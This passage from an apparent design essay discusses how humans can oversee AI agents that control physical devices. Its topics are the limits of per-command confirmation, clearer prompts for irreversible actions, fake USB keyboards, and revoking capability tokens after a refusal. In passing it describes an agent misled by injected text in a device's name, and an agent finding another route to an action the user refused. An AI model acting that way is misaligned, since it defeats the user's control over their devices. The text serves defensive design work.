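At 33 seconds per decision, one person could judge at most about 109 commands an hour. A robot arm can receive that many in a couple of minutes. A person therefore can't check every movement, and fixed limits have to handle the routine ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. For hardware, such actions might include unlocking a door, releasing a chemical or permanently changing a device's firmware. Anthropic's figures offer some support for asking less often and about larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented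 for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may simply have disliked more of the plans.

The Bridge should write the prompt, because an agent that has been misled will describe the command misleadingly. "Unlock the front door now, for a request that came from a camera's product name" gives a person much more information than "Run `door.unlock`?" To write such a prompt, the Bridge would need a record of what the agent had read, like the one Hossain and colleagues keep for files.

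Human confirmation is more promising for new devices, because they appear rarely and the person may have just plugged one in. Angel and colleagues suggest that Cinch could ask, "I see you just connected a keyboard. Is this right?" Someone who had plugged in one of FIN7's fake storage sticks would know they had not connected a keyboard. But the question is less useful for a webcam with a genuine button, because the webcam is also detected as a keyboard. An owner who had learned to accept the prompt for that webcam might accept a malicious keyboard in the next one. Angel and colleagues report no test of the prompt with users.

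A refusal must also apply to more than one command. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent may find another way to do what the user has just refused, and recommends letting users rule out the whole approach. With capability tokens, the Bridge could do this by withdrawing the permission. If a user refused a request to unlock a door, for example, the Bridge could issue a new token without `door.unlock`, and every later attempt at that operation would fail without another prompt.
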